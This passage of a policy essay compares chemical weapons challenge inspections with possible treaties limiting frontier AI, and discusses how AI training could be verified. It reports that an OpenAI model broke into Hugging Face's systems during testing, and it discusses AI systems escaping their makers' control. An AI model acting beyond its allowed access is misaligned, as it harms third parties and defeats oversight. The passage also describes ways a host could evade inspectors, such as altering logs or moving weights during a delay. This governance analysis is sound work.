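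The kind of violation also matters, because governments designed challenge inspections largely to find hidden stockpiles and factories, but many of the recent cases involve a small amount of poison or a common industrial chemical. The OPCW noted in 2025 that the procedure was designed for a different security and political environment. This explains the Navalny and Ukraine cases better than Syria, where other governments suspected a large undeclared programme and could name some of the sites.

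### Should a challenge be a last resort?

Members also disagree about when a challenge inspection is appropriate. Article IX says that states "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to settle their doubts by talking to each other. Developing countries take this to mean that a government should try the clarification procedure first and request an inspection only as a last resort. Developed countries point out that the same sentence protects the right to request an inspection at any time.

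Asada thinks the developed countries are right about the law but that the other view has some merit. The legal argument reflects a larger disagreement about how ordinary these inspections should become. Britain wanted members to use them fairly often, whenever they had serious concerns, because it believed regular use would deter cheating and make each inspection less dramatic. India compared an inspection to entering another person's house, which it said should not be "a casual, routine, repetitive activity". It worried that governments would abuse the right to request inspections if they became common.

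Each side's position makes the other side's goal harder to achieve. If governments treat a challenge inspection as a last resort, requesting one amounts to a grave accusation, which gives them another reason not to request one. But nobody can show that the procedure is safe for ordinary use until a government has used it.

To get around this, South Africa proposed in 2000 a purely technical inspection, somewhere between a routine visit and a challenge, that would answer questions without accusing anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, had adopted something similar in 1997, after discovering that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme partly in undeclared buildings at a complex its inspectors visited. States that accept the 1997 rules let the agency visit other places to resolve inconsistencies in their reports.

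Asada doubted that the Convention's members would agree to a new type of inspection, since they already accepted many routine ones and would want something in return. He suggested instead that one country request a challenge inspection of a friendly country to settle some technical question, which would make later requests less sensitive. European governments had made military inspections less sensitive in a similar way. Their 1986 agreement required a state to have doubts about another's compliance and to give reasons for requesting an inspection. By 1994 such requests had become routine, and governments dropped both requirements.

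No pair of friendly governments had tried Asada's idea by July 2025, although it needed no amendment to the treaty and would have carried little risk of retaliation or of exposing intelligence. Their inaction suggests that many governments are content to leave the procedure alone.

### Can an unused right deter cheating?

The best defence of challenge inspections is that they may constrain states even if nobody requests one. A government that wants to make chemical weapons has to consider that inspectors could arrive at any site within days. It may need to hide the work better, spread it across several places or keep it small, all of which cost money and make the weapons less useful. Some governments may have decided not to start a programme for this reason, but we can't know how many.

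Asada says that inspections deter violations only if they are possible at any time and have a real chance of finding a violation. The first condition depends on what governments do as well as what the treaty allows. A potential cheater can see that members accused Iran, Syria and Russia of serious violations without requesting a challenge inspection of any of them.

In the earlier example of Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring needed at least a 50 per cent chance of catching a secret programme. A challenge inspection might find the programme 80 per cent of the time, but the government planning the programme might see only a 5 per cent chance that anyone will request one. Challenge inspections would then have a 4 per cent chance (0.05 × 0.8) of catching it. For them to reach 50 per cent on their own, the chance of a request would have to be about 63 per cent.

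Satellites, defectors and routine inspections may also expose a weapons programme, so deterrence does not depend on challenge inspections alone. The record may understate the risk that a large, well-documented weapons factory would be inspected. Governments that would not request an inspection over a vial of poison might do so if they had photographs of a plant making nerve agent by the tonne. This is probably the strongest version of the deterrence argument, and no case since 1997 has clearly tested it.

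Syria is the most important evidence against the claim that inspections have constrained states. Its government kept a large undeclared programme and continued to use chemical weapons while any other member could have requested an inspection. But it was fighting for its survival in a civil war, so its behaviour may be a poor guide to how a more secure government would weigh the risk of being inspected.

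### Did governments expect to be inspected?

The history of the talks is mostly evidence against the more cynical explanation that states accepted challenge inspections because they never expected to face one. Britain held practice inspections at its nuclear weapons sites, and the United States fought for longer warning times, which would have made little sense if nobody expected an inspection to be requested.

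But governments could have prepared for inspections while expecting them to be rare. Each knew that a state it accused could accuse it in return. Some may have accepted the rules because they thought fear of retaliation would protect them from inspection, though there is little direct evidence of that. Members gave up the right to refuse challenge inspections, but none has had to let a challenge team into a secret site, so these inspections have so far intruded on sovereignty much less than the rules allow.

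Some political scientists had observed that states usually obey their treaties even without much threat of punishment. They concluded that most violations came from unclear rules or weak administration, and that help and discussion worked better than penalties. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that compliance might be high because most treaties ask for little. They called a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently than they would without it. A deeper treaty usually gives a state more to gain by cheating while others comply, so it needs stronger punishments to hold.

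Parts of the Convention's destruction record look shallow by this standard. Congress had ordered the destruction of America's old stockpile years before the treaty. Libya joined in 2004 and declared 23 tonnes of mustard agent and 3,300 unfilled aerial bombs, but its officials said they had already been planning to give up their chemical weapons. Syria made a deeper promise, because its government still wanted to use its chemical weapons, but it broke that promise.

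Routine inspections are harder to classify. They changed behaviour, since companies would not have opened their plants to foreign inspectors without the treaty, but they usually cost little, and the largest companies had asked for them. The promise to accept a challenge inspection could constrain a state much more, especially one with secret military sites. Members have never had to keep that promise, so their good record on other obligations is weak evidence that they would.

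Other members have punished Russia only mildly for serious violations. By February 2026 they had responded to its alleged weapons programme and attacks with statements, requests for clarification and exclusion from leading posts, according to FDD. That November Russia failed for the fourth consecutive time to win a seat on the Executive Council, receiving 46 votes and losing to Poland and Estonia, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported. Russia remains a member with a vote in the Conference and can request a challenge inspection of any government that accuses it.

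## Do those conditions hold for frontier AI?

Most governments would readily promise to stop criminals from using AI to make nerve gas. They would find it much harder to promise not to build AI systems that might escape their makers' control, because that would restrict their own laboratories and the companies they rely on to stay ahead of rivals. The conditions behind the chemical treaty therefore need to be checked separately for each kind of promise.

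### A misuse rule and a loss-of-control limit

Under a misuse rule, a government would punish people who used AI to cause serious harm, and it would require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities. Its own armed forces and intelligence agencies could carry on as before.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already have part of this duty, because Article VII obliges them to stop people from making chemical weapons, with or without AI. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) describes a March 2026 OPCW report on how AI might help such people. Software that plans chemical syntheses and predicts toxicity could let someone with less expertise design a harmful chemical. The OPCW wants AI companies to work with it but cannot compel them to disclose their test results. Anthropic has advertised for a chemical weapons specialist to design tests of its models, and OpenAI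 reportedly sought someone similar, but these specialists would answer to the companies.

A misuse rule would still burden developers and governments, though no government would lose a weapon or a research programme of its own. A developer that lets people download a model cannot monitor how they use it or take it back, so a strict rule might restrict such releases, which Chinese companies in particular make often. Governments would also need to write and enforce the laws, which some members of the Convention have neglected to do for chemical weapons.

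A loss-of-control limit might bar anyone from training an AI system above a certain capability level until they could show they could control it. Like Article I, it would bind the state itself, and it would have to cover development, because a system can cause harm before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's testing (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*). Rules that applied only to products on sale would not have covered that test.

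The limit would also have to cover military and intelligence laboratories, or a government could move the forbidden work there. And it would hold back companies whose success a government treats as a national interest.

### What governments have accepted so far

The US government has relied mainly on promises from companies. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement an accord that executives signed with President Donald Trump in September. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the accord as mainly self-regulation.

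The European Union's AI Act is binding, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). But the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU also has few frontier developers, so it is mostly regulating other countries' leading companies.

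Members of the US Congress have put forward three major AI proposals, none of which has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

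That last power comes closest to a loss-of-control limit, and if Congress granted it, the United States could restrain its own leading AI companies. But a later Congress could repeal the law, and China would have no right to check whether American developers were obeying it.

The United States and China have agreed on less than inspections. In September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, but the White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

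The United States and China may also have accepted a limit on their own armed forces. On 20 November Bessent said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement inconsistently, in one version as covering "any military decisions" and in another as covering only major actions. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement, but reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control.

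If Bessent described the agreement accurately, it is a form of self-constraint. Like the Geneva Protocol of 1925, it limits how armies may use a technology but leaves them free to develop it, and it provides no inspectors. It is also easy to accept as long as generals want to make the major decisions themselves. So far, the legally binding rules apply to companies, and the rules for governments are informal.

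### Military and economic value

Chemical weapons had lost much of their value to the superpowers, but the military value of AI is rising. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that today's wars had become "proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said algorithms reportedly shape decisions from intelligence gathering to the choice of targets.

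These systems can fail badly. On 28 February 2026 an American missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, where the Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. Wan and colleagues cite a press investigation that attributed the strike to a targeting failure in which Maven, the Pentagon's AI platform, used old data that still listed the building as military. But an army could respond to such a failure by updating its data and checking targets more carefully, without giving up the software.

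The commercial stakes are rising too. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, so it overstates the spending on AI. But it is still far larger than the $600 million a year in trade that the American chemical industry feared losing if the United States stayed outside the treaty.

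This investment would keep some of its value under a limit on AI, because companies could still sell their existing models, just as chemical plants kept making phosgene for plastics. But the chemical treaty banned something companies no longer made, while a limit meant to prevent loss of control would restrict the more capable systems that AI companies are now trying to build. A rule against misuse would be closer to the chemical case, because large AI companies don't want business from people planning poisonings.

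In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, the more a state would gain from cheating, the better the inspectors' chance of catching it must be. In the earlier example, a secret programme would bring a gain of 65, and inspectors needed a 50 per cent chance of catching it. If the gain rises to 100 and nothing else changes, they need an 89 per cent chance. Above 110, even certain detection would not deter cheating, because a cheater would expect to gain more than it could lose.

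The deal might also become more valuable, since a more dangerous race is more worth avoiding. If its value rose as fast as the gain from cheating, inspectors would not need to be much better at catching cheaters than before. Higher stakes therefore rule out an agreement only if governments think the value of winning the race has grown faster than the value of avoiding it.

President Trump has mostly talked about winning in AI. Asked in September whether the industry should slow down, he said the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Later that month, he told the United Nations that AI would be "bigger than the industrial revolution" (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

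### A thaw or a rivalry?

Relations between the United States and China are better than the word "rivalry" suggests. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and planned a fourth meeting in Miami in December. They held hands and briefly hugged at the November meeting in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

The meetings have changed less than their warm tone might suggest. After the first meeting, in Beijing, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) judged that strategic competition was unchanged and that the two sides would manage tensions rather than resolve them. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs either, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts valued the new working groups for keeping disputes from escalating.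 Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) called the détente fragile.

AI itself is one of the main disputes. Shortly before the May meeting, Michael Kratsios, who advises Trump on science, wrote in a White House memo that Chinese groups were stealing American companies' most advanced AI on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls so that data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need an American licence to give Chinese customers access to advanced American chips.

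The US government also opposes international rules in principle. On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). Kratsios said in September that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Stan adds that Washington has asked the G20, a group of major economies, not to govern AI.

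The Chinese government sounds more willing to cooperate. But in his remarks in Shenzhen, Xi named no system that China would refrain from building and no site that it would open to inspectors. If China is behind, it also has a reason to favour coordination, because common limits might slow the United States.

On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General Guterres urged governments to create a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). In September, Guterres had said that isolated, unverifiable pauses would not solve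 the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He cannot make governments join such a framework.

The chemical weapons talks of the 1980s showed that poor relations between rivals do not rule out an agreement. But the United States proposed a draft treaty in those talks in 1984, and neither it nor China has made a comparable offer on AI.

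Other governments could go ahead without them. Wan and colleagues recommend this for autonomous weapons and point to the ban on cluster munitions. In 2007 a group of states left a forum where any member could block progress and set a two-year deadline, and 111 states eventually signed the treaty. The United States, Russia and China did not. Wan and colleagues argue that the ban still made using the weapons more damaging to a government's reputation.

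This method could work for a misuse rule, since each new member leaves criminals fewer countries where they can operate freely. It is less promising for a loss-of-control limit. If the United States and China stayed out, most of the leading developers could continue, and the limit would mainly restrain countries that were not close to building the systems it covers.

### Has AI had its Iraq?

The victims of Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s were visible, and there was a government to blame. Other governments could easily imagine the same weapons killing their own soldiers. There is no publicly known case of an AI system escaping its developer's control and causing deaths on that scale. The Minab strike was deadly, but Wan and colleagues trace the problem to bad data and people who trusted it.

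The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence about control, because the model acted on its own. It got the president's attention. Trump said the administration was weighing tighter controls but also worried about falling behind China, according to Sinkewicz. By September, he was blaming the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" that were "bringing up things that won't happen".

Leading developers were among those giving the warnings. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. These warnings are in a sense stronger than those from chemical companies, because they come from people who are building AI and stand to make money from it. But sceptics can reply that warning about how dangerously powerful AI is also advertises it.

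Treasury Secretary Bessent is alarmed too, mainly about China. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*).

A government that fears its rival will want to restrict that rival. Washington's chip controls do this, much as Western export controls on chemicals did after Iraq's gas attacks. Alarm about AI is growing, but in Washington much of it leads people to argue for faster development.

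AI also lacks an older taboo like the one against poison gas. The American and Chinese governments now say that humans should control AI, which may be the start of a similar norm, but a government can say this while building more capable systems. A rule against misuse has firmer support, because treaties already ban chemical and biological weapons regardless of how they are designed.

### Would companies gain from common rules?

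Some AI companies have the same reason the chemical companies had to want rules that also cover their competitors. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate for a more capable model. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with public goals it describes as non-binding. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

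Sofi quotes a reply from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, saying that a company with this problem should push for stronger regulation. A limit that applied to every company would let a cautious one slow down without losing customers to a less cautious one. Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down fits this reasoning.

But a loss-of-control limit would subject AI companies to more than paperwork and inspections, because it would delay products that they have already spent heavily to develop. AI companies are also more divided than the chemical industry was. They sell different things, and the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times.

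Companies' statements are also weak evidence of what they would accept. A chief executive who calls for a slowdown has not agreed to a particular limit or said who may check it, whereas chemical manufacturers helped shape the rules for their own inspections. Smaller developers may suspect, as opponents of the chemical treaty did, that the largest companies want rules that only large companies can afford.

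Reluctant companies could be persuaded to accept inspections if refusing meant losing access to markets. The EU can already apply this pressure, because a company that resists its checks risks losing European customers. If the states that control the supply of advanced chips sold them only to members of an AI agreement, states that stayed out could lose far more than they did under the chemical treaty.

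### What would equal rules cost the leader?

Governments could write an AI limit that applied equally to everyone, as the chemical treaty does, but the leading country would give up more than those behind it.

Suppose the leading country's best system scores 100 on some agreed measure of capability and the second country's scores 80. Each improves by 40 points a year, so the leader is six months ahead. If both accept a ceiling of 120, the leader reaches it in six months and the follower draws level six months later. The leader has then given up an advantage it already had, while the follower has given up only the chance of overtaking.

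This example exaggerates the leader's loss. A country with more computing power could run more copies of the best permitted system, so it would keep some of its advantage under the ceiling. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips. China might therefore see an equal ceiling as unequal in practice and ask the United States to relax its chip controls in return, as developing countries in the chemical talks sought fewer barriers to trade.

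Countries far behind both leaders also worry about being kept from developing their own AI. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the November summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries basic computing power. A ceiling well above what these countries could build would barely restrict them. They would have more reason to object if only a few licensed states could run the most capable systems, an arrangement similar to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

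*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five security agreements, including the chemical treaty. It found that states with advanced capabilities often get extra influence, such as reserved seats on a governing board, while others get help with peaceful uses of the technology. Both provisions could make an AI agreement more attractive to governments outside the race, but neither compensates the leader for giving up its lead.

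### How the two kinds of limit compare

| Condition | Misuse rule | Loss-of-control limit |
|---|---|---|
| State can do without what it gives up | Yes | No, military and economic value is rising |
| Main rivals on good terms | Helpful, but many states could act without them | Only partly, and AI is one of the main disputes |
| Widespread alarm | Yes | Growing, but Washington worries more about China |
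| Taboo or earlier ban | Yes, for chemical and biological weapons | Only general statements about human control |
| Industry support | Likely, if rules are uniform | Divided |
| Equal obligations | Easy to write, and cheap for most states | Possible to write, but the leader gives up most |
| Secrets safe and checks effective | Less important | Unsettled |

A misuse rule meets most of the conditions, but it could still fail through neglect or because governments disagreed about models that anyone can download. A loss-of-control limit meets none of the conditions fully in late 2026. The first condition is the most serious problem, since governments seem to give up only weapons they can do without.

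### Could fear of losing control make up the difference?

The best reason for hope is that governments could come to value AI less even if it stayed just as powerful. Sarin in a shell does not act by itself, so an army that owns it mainly has to worry about leaks and theft. An AI system that its makers could not control might harm the state that built it as much as anyone else. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason not to build one, even if it distrusted its rivals and expected to beat them to it.

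The 1972 ban on biological weapons is a precedent, since armies had found those weapons too unpredictable. China and the United States have at least acknowledged risks from AI systems that do not act as their makers intend. They did so with more than 20 other countries at a British summit in 2023, according to Wasil and colleagues.

Coe and Vaynman's model has no term for such an accident, but one is easy to add. Suppose success would bring a gain of 120, which is too much for any deal to hold, but a successful programme might also produce a system that its owner cannot control, causing a loss of 500. If the government puts the chance of losing control at 9 per cent, the value of success falls to about 64 (0.91 × 120 − 0.09 × 500). That is close to its value in the original example, so inspectors again need only about an even chance of catching a secret programme.

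If the government puts the chance at 1 per cent, success is still worth about 114, and no amount of inspection makes the deal hold. The figures are invented, but they show how much could depend on officials' beliefs. Two governments with the same technology and inspectors could reach opposite decisions because one took the danger more seriously.

According to Daley, one reason this hope might fail is that the leader in frontier AI has no incentive to accept monitoring if a large enough lead would give it a lasting and decisive advantage. A country that expects to lose might welcome monitoring. Some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that neither could win, and that basis is missing if one side thinks it can win the AI race for good.

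A government may also doubt the danger, as Trump's remarks in September suggest he does. He said that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. Even a worried government might reason this way if it trusted its own engineers more than its rival's. Its fear of AI would then add to the race, because it would want to build the dangerous system safely before somebody careless built it.

The precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and secretly went on developing them until defectors exposed the programme. The weapons' unpredictability did not deter the Soviet government, perhaps because its scientists thought they could manage it. AI developers may be even more tempted to think they can manage unpredictability, because each new system is useful before it is dangerous and nobody knows exactly at what point it becomes dangerous.

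The outcome that the argument for hope describes is still possible, and events could make it more likely. A serious accident in a government's own laboratory would probably do more to bring it about than any warning from a company, because officials could not blame the accident on a rival or on "negative forces". Until then, the best sign that a government feared its own systems would be a decision to slow some of its own work before its rivals agreed to do the same. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced such a step.

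A government that was unsure whether its lead would last might accept a more limited agreement. Daley discusses one under which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Both could keep developing AI, so neither would have to decide that it could do without more capable systems. The agreement would reduce the risk of surprise and oblige each state to reveal some of its activity. But it would not stop either government from building a system it could not control.

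## Could inspectors check AI developers without taking their secrets?

An agreement to declare large training runs, such as the one Daley describes, would need inspectors to check the declarations. They would have to visit data centres that may hold a company's most valuable product and, in some cases, a rival army's work. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with a similar problem through managed access, which lets a host shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Some managed-access methods would work for AI, but the evidence of a forbidden training run is on the same computers as the secrets, and the tools for separating the two are not ready.

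### What inspectors could check

Developers train a frontier model by running thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks. This produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Training methods are valuable too, because a rival could use them to build its own model more cheaply.

| What inspectors check | What it can show | What it can give away |
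|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Whether the site could carry out a forbidden run | How much computing power a state has, and where |
| Electricity use | Roughly how hard the chips are working | How quickly a state can mobilise its chips |
| Records of each job | How the chips spent their time | Pace of experiments, military users |
| Code and training data | Whether a job matches its record | Training methods |
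| The model itself | What the model can do | The weights |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors could count AI chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could begin as soon as governments let inspectors in. New chips could also report their own location, which a checker would confirm by timing how quickly they respond to servers around the world. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake that chip's location.

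Measuring electricity use is less intrusive. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest using a site's energy use to estimate how many operations its chips performed, though this might catch only large violations. Inspectors would also learn little about what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could be used to distinguish training from other work if a government was trying to disguise the training.

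Inspectors would therefore need records. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of the jobs its chips run. Inspectors rerun some of the jobs to check the register, and the operator shows that the remaining chip time is too short for a forbidden run. This is like the stock audit at a thiodiglycol plant, but measured in hours of chip time instead of tonnes.

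*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an article by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari that came out of an April 2026 workshop at Uppsala University, points out that sarin has no civilian use, while one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. But sarin is the easy case for chemical inspectors, who also have to deal with phosgene and other chemicals that industry uses in bulk.

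A bigger difference is that chemicals leave traces. Krepon expected instruments to find nerve agent in a reaction vessel even after extensive cleaning. A chip used for a forbidden run last month can be serving customers today, with no trace of the earlier work. Logs and saved files might reveal the run, but the host controls them and could alter or delete them. Chemical inspectors can learn something from a plant that nobody has monitored before, whereas AI inspectors would need tamper-resistant records that the host began keeping long before anyone suspected it.

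### Who would ask for the inspection?

Suppose an agreement requires members to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations and let inspectors monitor it. One member has a declared data centre with 100,000 AI chips and says they spend nearly all their time serving customers. A rival suspects the site has trained an undeclared model in the past 90 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take the whole site 29 days, or about 32 per cent of its capacity over the period.

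The rival could request an inspection much as it would under the chemical treaty, by naming the site and explaining its concern without revealing its sources. Finding the site would be easier than in many chemical cases, because a large data centre uses a lot of power and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Explaining the concern would be harder, because the site's electricity use would also rise if it gained customers. The best evidence might therefore come from an employee whose identity the rival has to protect.

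The rival might also never ask for an inspection, just as no member of the chemical treaty has requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that challenge inspections go unused when a suspected state has a powerful patron. They propose an organisation that would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with any data that operators volunteer. An unusual pattern would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state would have to accuse another.

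An automatic trigger would address several of the reasons Asada gave for governments' silence. No government would have to reveal intelligence, damage relations with the suspected state or fear an inspection in return. The trigger would not address his worry that an inspection might clear a guilty state, and governments would still have to agree on what counts as unusual. They could set the threshold so high that nothing ever triggered an inspection. Some of the data would also come from the suspected state.

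False alarms would be common unless the trigger was very accurate. If the organisation checked 500 data centres every month and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each time, it would inspect innocent sites 60 times a year. That is fewer than the 200 industry inspections the OPCW planned for 2025, so it may be manageable. Frequent inspections might also become unremarkable, as Britain had hoped chemical ones would. But each false alarm would put an innocent host's secrets at some risk. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave how to calibrate the triggers to later work.

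### A five-day wait

Under the chemical treaty's deadlines, the host could keep inspectors out for about five days. In that time the data centre could complete about 17 per cent of a training run at the limit. More importantly, it could finish a run that was nearly done and send the weights elsewhere. Chemical inspectors watch the gates for tankers and trucks carrying drums, but someone could send a model over a network or carry it out on a drive.

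Daley argues that if an inspectorate finds a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model, its finding is informative but too late to serve as a warning. He wants monitoring during training and a fast procedure for challenges. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles may be a better precedent than the chemical treaty's 84-hour inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that under it, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left.

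Inspectors can monitor a site continuously without living there. The Uppsala article draws on a database of 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In that database, inspectors working for an international organisation used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one party to another. The article therefore recommends continuous monitoring as the main check on AI, with visits as a backup. The pattern does not show that remote monitoring would work for AI, since these organisations mostly watched physical things such as nuclear material and underground explosions.

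### Shielding secrets on a computer

Some managed access measures would carry over easily to AI sites once inspectors were inside. The host could remove papers from offices, cover equipment and keep inspectors away from rooms with no AI chips.

Random selection would probably work better than it did in Chamberlain's laboratory, because a large training run has to use a lot of chip time. If the host had falsely labelled 32 per cent of its chip time, and inspectors checked 20 equal blocks chosen at random, they would have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of picking at least one false block, though they would still need a way to recognise it.

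The chemical treaty's managed access rules let a host log off its computers to protect secrets, but at a data centre that would hide the evidence inspectors need. To confirm that chips were serving customers during a given period, inspectors might have to rerun the job with the host's code and model, the secrets it most wants to protect.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way for two governments to check each other's AI developers without seeing their secrets. As the chips run, trusted hardware turns the code and data into short strings called cryptographic commitments. A commitment does not reveal the data, but it lets the host prove later that it has not changed them. To let inspectors check a job, the host sends the real data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both governments have helped to build and secure. Computers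 there confirm that the data match the commitment, run an agreed test and report only the result, such as whether the job broke the rules.

The OPCW's blinded instruments work on the same principle. They can miss a poison that is not in their database, and an automatic test might similarly miss a training method its designers had not thought of.

The commitments could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have, or from new devices that record everything passing through the network. The chip features might not withstand attacks by a skilled intelligence service. The network devices might take only months to design and build, but Harack and colleagues say many questions remain about using them on a large scale. They judge that governments could not verify rules for data centres today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart call computing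 infrastructure that both rivals trust "a tall order".

A simpler method would restrict the chips instead of examining their work. Training a large model across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering a customer requires much less. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables without needing to see any code. The chemical treaty similarly limits the size of reaction vessels for Schedule 1 chemicals. But the operator also could not use the site for lawful training runs that needed more than one group.

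Military work creates a different problem, because the same chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment. That would make data centres more like nuclear power plants, which are separate from most military secrets. Separation would not help if a military model ran on the inspected chips themselves. The same report also suggests research into data centres built in containers, which inspectors could verify before an army moved them to a secret location.

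### What would count as a finding?

The inspectors would probably find chip time that the host could not explain, rather than a model labelled as forbidden. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish audited accounts of how they use their chips. In their example, 7 per cent of a company's computing power is idle because chips are broken, held in reserve or not yet in service. Seven per cent of the suspected data centre's computing power would be too little for a run of 10²⁶ operations, so the host could leave that much unexplained and still show that it had complied.

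A dispute over how to classify research would be harder to settle, because some safety research can also make models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define the term for limits on company research and concluded that the boundary was too fuzzy for a perfect definition. They preferred restricting too much work to restricting too little. A company trying to slow down might accept that, but a government accused of cheating could say that the inspectors had misunderstood a lawful project.

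Governments would also have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, Daley recalls, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody could verify compliance.

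Even a clear finding of a violation might have little effect. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) draws this lesson from the OPCW's experience with Syria. In 2021 the organisation suspended some of Syria's privileges for violating the treaty, but tougher measures failed in the UN Security Council, where Russia supported Syria and had a veto. The United States and China also have vetoes, so each could protect itself and its friends. Wasil still thinks inspectors would be useful, because governments need reliable information before they can decide what to do. An automatic trigger can start an inspection, but governments would still have to act on the result.

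### When a smaller run is enough

A limit of 10²⁶ operations may also be too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Under the agreement in the example, a developer could have trained any of those models without declaring it.

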